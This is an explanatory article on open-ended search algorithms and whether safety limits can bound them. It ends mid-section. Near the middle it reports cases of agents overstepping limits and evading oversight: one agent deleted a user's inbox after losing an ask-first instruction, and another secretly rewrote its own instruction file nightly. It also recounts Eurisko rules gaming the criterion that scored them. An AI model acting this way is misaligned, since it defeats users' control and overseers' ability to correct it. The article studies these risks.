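# Setting constraints on open-ended search for novelty

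## How open-ended search works

Open-ended search is a family of algorithms that keep producing new things without a fixed goal or stopping point. An ordinary search algorithm, by contrast, looks for the best answer to a stated problem, such as the shortest route or the fastest robot, and stops when it finds one. An open-ended search makes variants of what it already has, keeps them, and makes further variants from those. Researchers have used such methods to evolve walking robots, simulated landscapes, mathematical programs and AI agents that rewrite their own code. In this field, an *artifact* is anything the search produces, and the *archive* is the store of past artifacts that the search builds on.

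Open-ended search methods grew out of evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and lets the better ones reproduce. They also owe much to artificial life, whose researchers build simulated worlds in the hope that evolution inside them will keep producing new forms. In Tierra, a virtual computer on which self-copying programs competed for resources, parasites appeared, followed by programs immune to them. But Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing new forms, as *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) recounted. The paper proposed rewarding novelty directly as a shortcut.

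The lack of a goal also creates a safety problem. Because no goal defines a successful result beforehand, designers can't list what an open-ended search will produce and check the list for harmful items. Whether they can set limits that keep the products safe, and how much those limits would reduce the search's inventiveness, depends a good deal on how the search works.

### Why its inventors dropped the objective

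Directed search needs an objective function, which scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, varies them and scores the results. This works as long as each step towards the goal also raises the score. Otherwise, the search gets stuck at a *local optimum*, a candidate that scores higher than all its near neighbours but is still far from the goal.

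Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. Their simplest example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must push the fingers together, which seems to make escape harder. A robot learning to walk faces the same problem. An objective that rewards distance covered will favour a robot that falls a long way forward, but falling further does not lead to walking.

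A *stepping stone* is an artifact that has little value itself but later leads to a valuable one. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to predict which stepping stones lead to it, because they may not resemble it. Nobody can design an objective function to reward stepping stones they cannot identify in advance. Lehman and Stanley therefore rewarded any artifact that behaved differently from earlier ones, since it might turn out to be a stepping stone.

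Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze, using an evolutionary algorithm to vary the small neural network that controlled each robot. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for stopping near the end point, and the other rewarded them for stopping where no robot had stopped before. All other settings were the same. In a hard maze, with dead ends that run close to the end point, the version that rewarded novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The version that rewarded closeness to the end point succeeded in 3, and random selection succeeded in 4.

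That result depends on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for objective-based search. Outside the maze, a robot can always stop somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search therefore did well partly because the walls confined it, so one cannot assume that every limit on such a search reduces what it finds.

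### Novelty search, step by step

To reward difference, an algorithm needs a way to measure it. The designer chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, written b(x), which is a list of features by which the algorithm compares two artifacts. In the maze, b(x) is simply the pair of coordinates where the robot stops. Novelty search then runs as follows:

1. Create a population of random artifacts.
2. Run each artifact x and record b(x).
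3. Give x a *novelty score*, the average distance from b(x) to its nearest neighbours.
4. If the score exceeds a set threshold, put x in the archive for good.
5. Take the highest scorers as parents, make altered copies of them, and return to step 2.

The score in step 3 is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(b(x), b(μ₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(μₖ))]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k artifacts, in the archive and the current population together, whose descriptors lie nearest to b(x). The designer settles k by trial and picks the distance measure to suit the problem.

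Suppose k = 2, the threshold is 3, and three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). A new robot, P, stops at (3, 4). Its distances to the three points are 5, 4 and 3, so its score is the mean of the two smallest, 3.5, and it enters the archive. Another new robot, Q, stops at (0, 1). Its two smallest distances are 1 and 3, so its score is 2 and it does not enter. The scores would be the same if the end point of the maze were right beside Q, because the formula does not include the goal. If a later robot also stops at (3, 4), its two smallest distances are 0, to P, and 3, so it scores only 1.5. Because a behaviour scores lower when it is repeated, the search is pushed outwards.

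Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why searching for novelty does not amount to trying everything. First, many networks produce the same behaviour, and physics and the robot's body limit which behaviours are possible, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than networks. Second, their evolutionary method starts with tiny networks and adds parts gradually, so simple behaviours turn up before complicated ones.

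Much depends on the descriptor, because the designer who picks it decides which differences count, even in a search with no goal. Lehman and Stanley lengthened the descriptor from 2 numbers to 400 by recording the robot's position 200 times along the way, and the search did about as well as before. They also used the objective itself, closeness to the end point, as the descriptor. That measure can treat robots that stop at opposite ends of the maze as alike, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

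### The MAP-Elites grid

Novelty search selects artifacts for being new, regardless of their quality. *Quality-diversity search* also considers quality, and looks for many different artifacts, each good of its kind. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes it as sampling the best performer from every region of behaviour. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

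The designer supplies a performance measure f(x) and a descriptor b(x), then divides the range of each feature in the descriptor into intervals to form a grid. For robots, f(x) might be speed, and the grid might have height along one side and weight along the other. The algorithm fills some cells with random robots. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the robot in it, measures the copy, and finds the cell that matches the copy's height and weight. If that cell is empty, the copy goes there. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the faster robot and discards the other.

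Suppose one cell covers robots that are 1.2 to 1.3 metres tall and weigh 40 to 50 kilograms, and its current occupant runs at 2 metres per second. A new robot of that size that runs at 1.8 metres per second is discarded, even if it is the second fastest ever made. A robot that crawls at 0.3 metres per second is kept if it is the only one of its height and weight. Robots compete only within their own cell, so a poor artifact of an unusual kind can still become a parent. According to Mouret and Clune, the best robot for one cell may well descend from a robot in a distant cell.

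MAP-Elites does not reward novelty, and Pugh and his co-authors point out that the plain version may therefore be slow to find new kinds of behaviour. Variety still accumulates because a filled cell never empties. An empty cell can mean either that no robot of that height and weight is physically possible or that the search has failed to find one, and the grid looks the same in both cases.

The method began in robotics but is now used in other fields. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists AlphaEvolve, Google's system for finding new mathematical results, among its recent uses, along with the search for adversarial prompts that make Meta's language model Llama 3 behave badly.

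### Language models that write the variants

Older systems created variants through random changes, such as adding a connection to a small network. Current systems often generate variants with a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model, which can make sensible changes to a whole program. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI agents that write software. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the newer system makes the change and tests it.

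The archive starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Each round has four stages:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting child on coding tasks, ten at first and more if it does well.
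4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Changes to the agents included more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a process for making several attempts and choosing the best. All the gains came from the code around the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, which did not change.

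Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. A version without an archive, which always modified its latest agent, reached 23.0%. A version that always picked the highest scorer as parent reached 39.7%. Along the best agent's lineage, scores twice fell below a parent's before rising above all earlier ones, as expected if weaker agents can serve as stepping stones. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because the repeated runs they report are on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark. One SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 without the archive.

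*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written procedure that the agents cannot change produces the proposals in stage 2. That suits coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself, but getting better at other tasks does not have the same effect. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications in a single program, and either part can change. The starting instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code.

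The researchers ran each method five times. In one task the agents had to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710. This overstates the gain, because the starting agent scored zero only by giving its answers in the wrong format. Without an archive the median stayed at 0.0, although the runs varied widely. The agents also built tools to help themselves improve, including a log of past scores and a written memory of what had worked. When moved to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, the evolved agents produced better graders there too, while the starting agent made almost no progress.

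### The pull of the benchmark

Both systems are only partly goal-free. An *explicit incentive* is the selection rule actually coded into a search, as opposed to what its designer hopes for. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves a fraction α of its benchmark tasks, and already has n working children, becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

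The left-hand factor favours agents that score well on the benchmark. An agent that solves half its tasks gets 0.5 and one that solves a fifth gets about 0.047, so if neither has children, the better agent is about ten times as likely to reproduce. The right-hand factor, which the researchers call a novelty bonus, favours agents with fewer working children. Once the better agent has nine, its weight has fallen to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's if that agent still has none.

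This bonus measures how little an agent has been used as a parent, without any descriptor or distance. A child almost identical to its sibling gets the same full bonus as a radically new design. The test for entry to the archive does not measure difference either. Variety comes from the language model's proposals and from the rule that every archived agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent. Hyperagents use nearly the same formula, but replace the midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far, which rises as the archive improves. Other systems come closer to rewarding novelty itself by asking a foundation model which artifacts humans would find interesting.

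Zhang, Hu and colleagues contrast their system's reliance on a single objective with "true open-ended processes", and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list the fixed set of tasks among the limits of hyperagents. The benchmark may therefore be as much a cause of either system's good or bad behavior as the open-ended search.

### A definition: novel and learnable

Such mixed cases raise the question of what counts as open-ended. Both papers cite the definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). A system is open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

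To make this exact, they imagine an observer who watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, some later artifact will always be harder to predict than the ones before it. The system is learnable if

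for every T, and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, seeing more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A noisy television shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. If the screen shows only static, the observer gradually learns the odds of each dot being light or dark, which is all there is to learn, and is not surprised after that. The static is learnable but has no lasting novelty, so it is not open-ended. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one. This sequence is not open-ended either, because it is novel but cannot be learned.

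Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time span as well as on the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them, so the machine would be open-ended only for a human student. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of variants of simulated tasks, was open-ended for about a month, after which it produced little that was new. A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended, because an observer could in principle learn everything in that text.

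A behaviour can have a high novelty score without being surprising. If each robot stops one metre further along a straight line than the last, every robot lands away from all the others and keeps earning a reward, but an observer who has spotted the pattern can predict each stop exactly.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) criticise this definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, arguing that an agent can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They would instead measure the minimum an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward, and they call an environment open-ended if that minimum can keep growing in proportion to time. A row of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify the best one and nothing useful remains to learn. Their measure requires a reward, so it does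 not apply to searches without one, such as novelty search.

### Five places for a limit

Designers can set limits at each of the loop's four steps (proposing, testing, storing and selecting) and again when artifacts leave the laboratory. The two self-modifying systems already have some limit at all five points.

- *What the search may propose.* Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine may change their own Python code but not the rules of the search. For hyperagents the evaluator, the task data and the underlying model are off limits as well. Some limits are only words in a prompt: the model that proposes improvements has instructions not to install extra software directly and not to write loops that might never end.
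- *Where the search tests an artifact.* Both groups run agent-written code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with time limits and little or no network access. A sandbox restricts what an artifact can do during the test and leaves the artifact itself unchanged.
- *What enters the archive.* Both systems admit only agents that work. On SWE-bench only 51.3% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could still edit code, so nearly half left no descendants. This is a *minimal criterion*, a pass-or-fail condition on having offspring, and a designer could make safety such a condition. An artifact that fails it is lost as a stepping stone too.
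- *Which entries become parents.* An artifact can stay on record and have no descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this to any agent with a perfect score, since it has nothing left to gain on the benchmark. In the main experiments of both papers the agents cannot edit the rule that picks parents.
- *What the developers release.* Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not use their evolved agents in real software work, and planned to leave out of the public release any component that grants elevated access to a computer. They also planned to publish the complete archive, with every change to the code. A limit at this point costs the search nothing, because it acts only after the search has made the artifact.

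## The view that such a search cannot be bounded in advance

To set a limit at any of these five points, a designer has to know beforehand what to forbid. Some researchers doubt that anyone can know this about a search built to keep producing new things. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether designers can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. Lehman had helped to invent novelty search and Clune MAP-Elites. The three argue that an open-ended search is a complex system whose starting conditions are so far from its eventual products that even a subtle change at the start can have effects nobody could predict. They left the question open because such a search may also have large-scale regularities that designers could learn to use. Later writers have looked for formal arguments.

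### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of incentive. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes for, which normally includes doing no harm even if nobody writes that down. The *explicit incentives* are the coded selection rule. *Agent incentives* are the drives of the agents that the search produces, if those agents can learn. Harm can arise wherever two of these levels differ.

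The ideal objective and the explicit incentives can differ in directed search too. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. But in directed search the coded rule is a direct translation of what the designer wants, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the rule is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Lehman and Stanley wanted robots that reached the end of a maze, but the rule they coded rewarded robots for stopping somewhere new. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to an economic regulator or a body that allocates research funds, which sets the conditions but only indirectly influences the results. They therefore expect safety problems to be harder in open-ended search than in directed search.

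Rohin Shah, summarising the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, was less convinced that open-ended search is a separate case. He expected the safety work to look much like the work needed for powerful AI built by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, with differences in difficulty but not in kind. He seems right that the levels don't set open-ended search apart, since a network trained on one fixed reward can also acquire drives that its designers never intended. The case for treating it separately therefore depends on how indirect the designer's influence is, which varies between systems. That influence is much more direct in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a benchmark score strongly affects which agents reproduce, than in pure novelty search.

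### What evolution did with its incentive

Biological evolution is the one open-ended search known to have produced general intelligence, and Ecoffet and colleagues use it as a case study. Its explicit rule is to survive and reproduce, which does not include intelligence. The agents it produced follow proxies instead. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Sexual desire once led reliably to children, but people now use birth control. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control agents through the selection rule, because over billions of years that rule produced a species that understands it and works around it.

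Ecoffet and colleagues also see something hopeful in human evolution. They analyse evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence, and by that standard humanity's departure from the explicit incentive to reproduce was a success. Creativity, love, justice and a society that helps its members flourish would all have disappeared as inefficient if people had devoted everything to reproduction. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humanity got beyond that incentive. Much AI safety research aims for the opposite, an AI whose incentives stay tied to its designers' own. One reason is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips because that is its goal, even though it can understand how trivial the goal is. An agent able to question its goal might be less dangerous, so designers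 of an open-ended search might even want its products to outgrow the coded rule.

A weak point in this argument is that humans judge humanity to have turned out well by values that evolution and culture gave them. The designer of an open-ended search is in the position of evolution, and the AI is in the position of humanity. An AI that departed from its explicit incentives could likewise approve of the result even if its designers did not. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the truth of moral realism matters here. If there are objective moral truths, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach the same judgements as people, but philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

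Human attempts to steer living things have had mixed results too. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia did nothing to solve the problem they were meant to address, and they caused severe ecological damage. Evidence is also divided on whether evolution would take the same course if it ran again. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this and offer few confident recommendations.

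### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for safety research before anyone deploys open-ended AI agents, try to derive the difficulty from the definition of open-endedness. They start from the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, under which some later artifact is always harder for the observer to predict. Write P(t, T) for the probability that the observer, having seen the first t artifacts, gives to the artifact that then turns up as number T. As before, E is the average over chance. Their result is that

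for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[P(t, T′)] < E[P(t, T)].

In an open-ended system, however long an observer has watched, any future artifact will be followed by a later one that the observer thinks less likely. Sheth and colleagues conclude that such systems are inherently unpredictable, which limits anyone's ability to foresee harmful products. They imagine a system that makes one scientific discovery after another. Most are harmless, but one helps somebody make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody could have identified it at the start. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some reason to expect behaviour that scores well.

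The derivation assumes that a lower prediction error goes with a higher probability. This holds for a single prediction when error is measured, as usual, by the negative logarithm of the probability, but it can fail for averages. Suppose the observer always gives artifact 10 a probability of 1/2, an error of 1 bit. The observer gives artifact 20 a probability of 1 in half the runs, an error of 0, and 1/16 in the other half, an error of 4 bits. The average error rises from 1 bit to 2, as novelty requires, but the average probability also rises, from 0.50 to 0.53.

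This can be repaired by leaving out probabilities and letting "unpredictable" mean that the expected error is large. But that only restates the novelty condition, so the formal step adds nothing to the definition. The step is also only as secure as the definition, and Zhu and Van Roy hold that the field still has no rigorous definition of open-endedness. Finally, the formula describes an observer who stops learning at time t, whereas under the definition's other condition, learnability, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artifact.

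### The certificate that expires

Unpredictable products are a safety problem only if some of them do harm, so Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm. Let x_T be artifact number T, h(x_T) the harm it does, which is zero or more, and M_t everything the observer has learned from the first t artifacts. The estimated risk is

R(t, T) = E[h(x_T) | M_t],

the harm that the observer expects from artifact T, given what the observer knows at time t. An artifact counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no greater than a threshold ε that the designer chooses. The certificate fails over time if

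there are t < T < T′ with R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε.

The idea is that a safety judgement about today's artifacts may not hold for the more novel ones to come. That is sensible, but the formula describes a milder problem. Both estimates come from the same observer at the same moment t. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and after 100 artifacts the observer puts the risk of number 110 at 0.002 and the risk of number 1,000 at 0.05. The condition holds, but the observer already has a warning about number 1,000 and can halt the search long before it arrives. A certificate really expires when the observer passes an artifact and later has to take the judgement back:

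there are t < s < T′ with R(t, T′) ≤ ε and R(s, T′) > ε.

How often this can happen depends on how accurate the observer's probabilities are. If they are accurate, today's estimate is the average of all the estimates the observer might hold later. An artifact with an estimated risk of 0.001 then has at most a one in ten chance of later reaching the threshold of 0.01. Even with accurate estimates, a search that never stops is a problem, because the threshold applies to each artifact separately. If each artifact has one chance in a thousand of doing harm, a thousand artifacts will on average include one harmful one. The same problem affects any process that produces many things, novel or not.

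Neither version of the failure follows from open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an open-ended system. During training it kept finding ways of playing that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them, yet the rules of Go bounded its play from the start. A chess program could likewise keep producing new and instructive games within fixed rules. Let h be 1 for a game that contains an illegal move and 0 for any other. If the program can choose only from the list of legal moves, R(t, T) is 0 for every t and every T, and the certificate never expires. The number of possible chess games is finite, but no human observer could see more than a tiny fraction of them. The observer cannot predict which game comes next, but the certificate does not depend on that prediction.

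Sheth and colleagues concede a closely related point. They write the same kind of condition for alignment, replacing the estimated risk with an alignment loss, which is lower when an artifact fits human values better. They then say that a failure of alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because deriving it also requires a notion of what humans value.

Sheth and colleagues also point to cases from 2026 involving OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. One agent had an instruction to ask before acting on its user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox while the user was unable to stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the drift for two weeks. The email case is poor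 evidence about open-ended search, since an agent with a fixed task could lose an instruction in the same way. The self-edited file is more relevant because the system changed the instructions meant to guide it. Sheth and colleagues describe such agents as precursors of open-ended systems.

### The missing premise

The argument also needs the premise that whether a new artifact is harmful depends on features the evaluator has not met before. This is false in chess, where the rules settle whether any possible move is legal. But consider a search for walking robots. Its designers know that robots hurt people by falling on them or running into them, so they reject any robot that is too heavy or too fast. A later robot that is light and slow but drags itself along by whipping a thin steel cable would pass both tests, yet be dangerous for a reason the tests do not measure. The observer's probabilities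 are wrong here, so the reassuring calculation about one case in ten no longer applies.

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that the most important discoveries are new concepts, such as number or entropy, and that a fixed evaluator cannot score objects it was never designed to represent. They distinguish this problem from a delay in getting results. A drug may need years of trials, but researchers know in advance what a successful trial would look like, whereas the standard for judging a new concept may not exist until people have used the concept for a while. Cao and Yang therefore expect a truly open-ended system to revise its own standards of judgement, and warn that the mechanism that makes it open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. A system that can change its evaluator may drift from its original aims, exploit its own signals of success or create harmful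 concepts.

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, is an early example of a system exploiting its own signals. The program applied rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb, including those that judged what was worth pursuing. Cao and Yang recount that some rules survived by taking over the criterion that scored them. This shows that an evaluator can fail when it is part of the search, but it is weak evidence about an evaluator that the search cannot alter.

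Cao and Yang write mainly about how to recognise the value of a new idea. Applying their argument to harm takes an extra step, though a plausible one, since people may also discover a new kind of harm only through use. They describe their framework as conceptual and know of no clear example of a system that invents concepts and revises its own standards across domains. They rank AlphaEvolve much lower because people supply both the language it searches in and the test it must pass. But the premise can also be true of far simpler systems. The search in the example of the robot with the cable invented no concept, and the premise held simply because the designers had measured too little.

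Whether a search can be bounded in advance depends on the harm. Designers can rule out a harm if they can compute it from features that every possible artifact has, as with illegal moves. They cannot do so if it depends on things they have not thought to measure, or if it arises only when artifacts interact. Sheth and colleagues raise the possibility that components that are each well aligned could produce harm together, which a certificate for each component would not reveal.

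### Rice's theorem

Another argument does not depend on novelty. A designer might want a checker that reads any program and always correctly determines whether that program would ever delete a user's files. For any program Q, someone could write a new program that runs Q in a simulation, where Q cannot delete real files, and then deletes the user's files if Q finishes. The new program would delete the files if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

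Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain command. A search that can write any program could in principle produce the cases on which a given checker fails.

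Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. Let φ_x be what program x computes, P the set of safe behaviours, and Φ the rule that turns program x into its successor Φ(x). The question is which programs keep their safety status through one step, that is, which belong to the set

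{x : φ_x is in P if and only if φ_Φ(x) is in P}.

Gumbau Mezquita assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never gives an answer counts as unsafe and stays so. Some programs then belong to the set and others do not. He also assumes that programs which behave alike have successors which behave alike, so membership in the set depends only on behaviour. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide membership. He concludes that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after its next change, unless it has stopped changing what it computes.

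That conclusion goes further than the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and each step turns a program into one that answers on no input except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe. No algorithm can decide which programs keep their status, because none can decide which were safe to begin with. But if a program is known to be safe, it is also known that its successor will be unsafe. A weaker claim does hold, since one can construct rules of change under which the successor's safety depends on whether some other program ever finishes, and no algorithm can predict the successor's safety under those rules.

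The assumption that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike also fits existing systems poorly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two agents that behave identically but have different code could easily receive different edits. Gumbau Mezquita adds that his result concerns what an algorithm can certify once and for all, and does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### What a strict check can still do

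Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a designer can settle for one that errs only by rejecting safe programs. For example, a rule might reject any program containing a command that deletes files. If the programming language offers no other way to delete files, no program that passes can delete them. The rule also wrongly rejects programs that contain the command but would never reach it. An open-ended search can tolerate such mistakes better than an engineer who must approve one particular program, because it can discard a doubtful candidate and generate another, though it may lose stepping stones by doing so.

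*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard. The paper stresses that this result concerns arbitrary systems, and that developers can still build a system with guarantees from the ground up instead of trying to align an arbitrary existing one. Gumbau Mezquita objects to one version of this approach, in which developers use only machines that are certain to halt. He says exhaustive search can check the safety of such machines in a fixed, finite environment but may take impossibly long, and that no algorithm can give a guarantee covering every finite environment.

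His trilemma is that no checker can at once be sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (recognising every safe one) and fast (finishing in a reasonable time). A strict check gives up completeness. He is also sceptical of practical checks, and shows that a self-modifying program can pass every test at every stage and still misbehave on an untested input. The proof applies to checks based on a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A rule about the code works differently, because a program with no means of deleting files cannot delete them on any input.

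However, strict checks on code suit only harms that require a particular command or permission. Misleading a user or giving bad medical advice requires no specific command that could be banned. The checks also reveal little about agents like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which let a language model write and run commands as they go, because a dangerous command may not appear in the agent's own code.

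### Replies to the view

Sheth and colleagues do not think the difficulty makes limits pointless. They answer three alternative views:

- *Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control.* They reply that coordination in controlled experiments is no evidence of reliable self-regulation, and that over long periods group dynamics can also amplify failures.
- *Open-ended search makes AI more robust, for instance by generating attacks against which developers can harden a model.* They accept this as an important benefit. But the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system has moved beyond the conditions in which people tested it.
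- *Open-ended systems may be so hard to constrain that safety measures will either fail or stifle them.* They reply that they are not asking for broad restrictions on development, and that finding risks early can preserve the benefits and avoid a rushed overreaction later.

The reply to the last of these answers the worry about stifling research better than the worry that limits will not work. On the second worry, Sheth and colleagues suggest research directions, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, but say these are not complete solutions. They also hold that safety, speed and novelty trade off against one another, so on their account even a limit that works would reduce speed or novelty.

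Hughes and colleagues reply that a system must, by definition, be learnable to be open-ended, so it stops being open-ended for people once its artifacts become too complex for them to follow. They therefore treat human understanding as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. On this view, an unintelligible, uncontrollable search fails by the field's own standard.

Learnability is a weak safeguard because a system can keep running after it stops meeting the definition. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. At some point in its training, an average player can no longer learn anything from its style of play, although an expert still can. The program keeps improving after that point. Learnability also requires only that more experience reduces the observer's error, without specifying by how much. An observer whose error on some future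 artifact falls from 10 bits to 9.99 after another year of watching meets the condition but is hardly better able to spot a danger.

Learnability does support the more modest practice of renewing the certificate as the search proceeds. Hughes and colleagues lean the same way. They suggest that some safety problems may be impossible to foresee but solvable once they appear, and they want systems whose safety improves as new risks emerge. This approach depends on people being able to notice the first harmful artifact and recover from it.

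## The view that unsafe candidates should be barred from the archive

If people are to renew a safety certificate while a search runs, a failed check must have some consequence inside the loop, and an obvious one is exclusion from the archive. On this view, an artifact must pass a safety test before it can survive and have descendants, and the search may produce anything that passes. Nobody has to predict the products, because the test applies to each artifact after the search has made it. Researchers in evolutionary computation developed the algorithms for conditions such as solving a maze or being a playable game level, so most of the evidence concerns those conditions and bears on safety only indirectly.

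### A condition that every survivor must meet

A limit of this kind can be compatible with open-endedness. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions that any open-ended evolution must satisfy, the first of which is that individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, an organism has to build and maintain the means of copying itself, and a lineage that loses this ability ends. Soros and Stanley argue that without such a rule, a population can degenerate into trivial behaviour. Unlike a score, a minimal criterion does not rank the individuals that pass. Ranking them could eliminate a stepping stone that looks mediocre.

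Soros and Stanley's other conditions are that new individuals create new ways of meeting the criterion, that individuals choose how and where to interact with the world, and that their size and complexity have no built-in limit. The criterion can therefore stay fixed, as long as the ways of meeting it multiply. In their example, giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.

Soros and Stanley tested part of this in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature gets one attempt to plant itself, which succeeds only where the colours around it roughly match its own. Every creature that succeeds gets a turn to reproduce, and there is no other competition. Planted creatures stay in the world and give later ones new colours to match. Soros and Stanley ran the world ten times in this form and ten times with creatures that could not sense one another, for 50,000 reproductions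 each time. Only the normal populations spread out and diversified, and they did so in every run. The variance in the creatures' positions, a measure of how varied their paths were, averaged 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the others with one starting creature, and 1,579 and 625 with another.

This experiment removed only the new opportunities and kept the minimal criterion in both versions, so it shows that a population can go on diversifying under a pass-or-fail condition. Soros and Stanley hypothesize that evolution needs such a condition, but this has not been established. They also expect the criterion's strictness to matter, since one that is too easy gives dull results and one that is too demanding restricts the search. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats strictness as a way to control evolution's speed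 and open-endedness.

If candidates must pass a safety test before they can reproduce, the search must start from one that already passes, because otherwise nothing can reproduce and the run ends. Soros and Stanley had to run a separate novelty search to find their first planter. A safe starting point is often easier to find, since a designer can begin with a small program whose behaviour is well understood. But a safety test alone is a trivial criterion in Soros and Stanley's sense, because a program that does nothing harms nobody and a population could pass by becoming inert. The safety test would have to be combined with a test of whether the candidate does something.

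### Giving failures no credit

Lehman and Stanley had already built an algorithm on the same idea. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) they described natural evolution as a process that finds many ways of doing the same thing, namely surviving and reproducing, and proposed searching directly for new ways of meeting fixed criteria. *Minimal criteria novelty search* changes one line of ordinary novelty search:

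score(x) = ρ(x) if x meets the criteria, and 0 if it does not.

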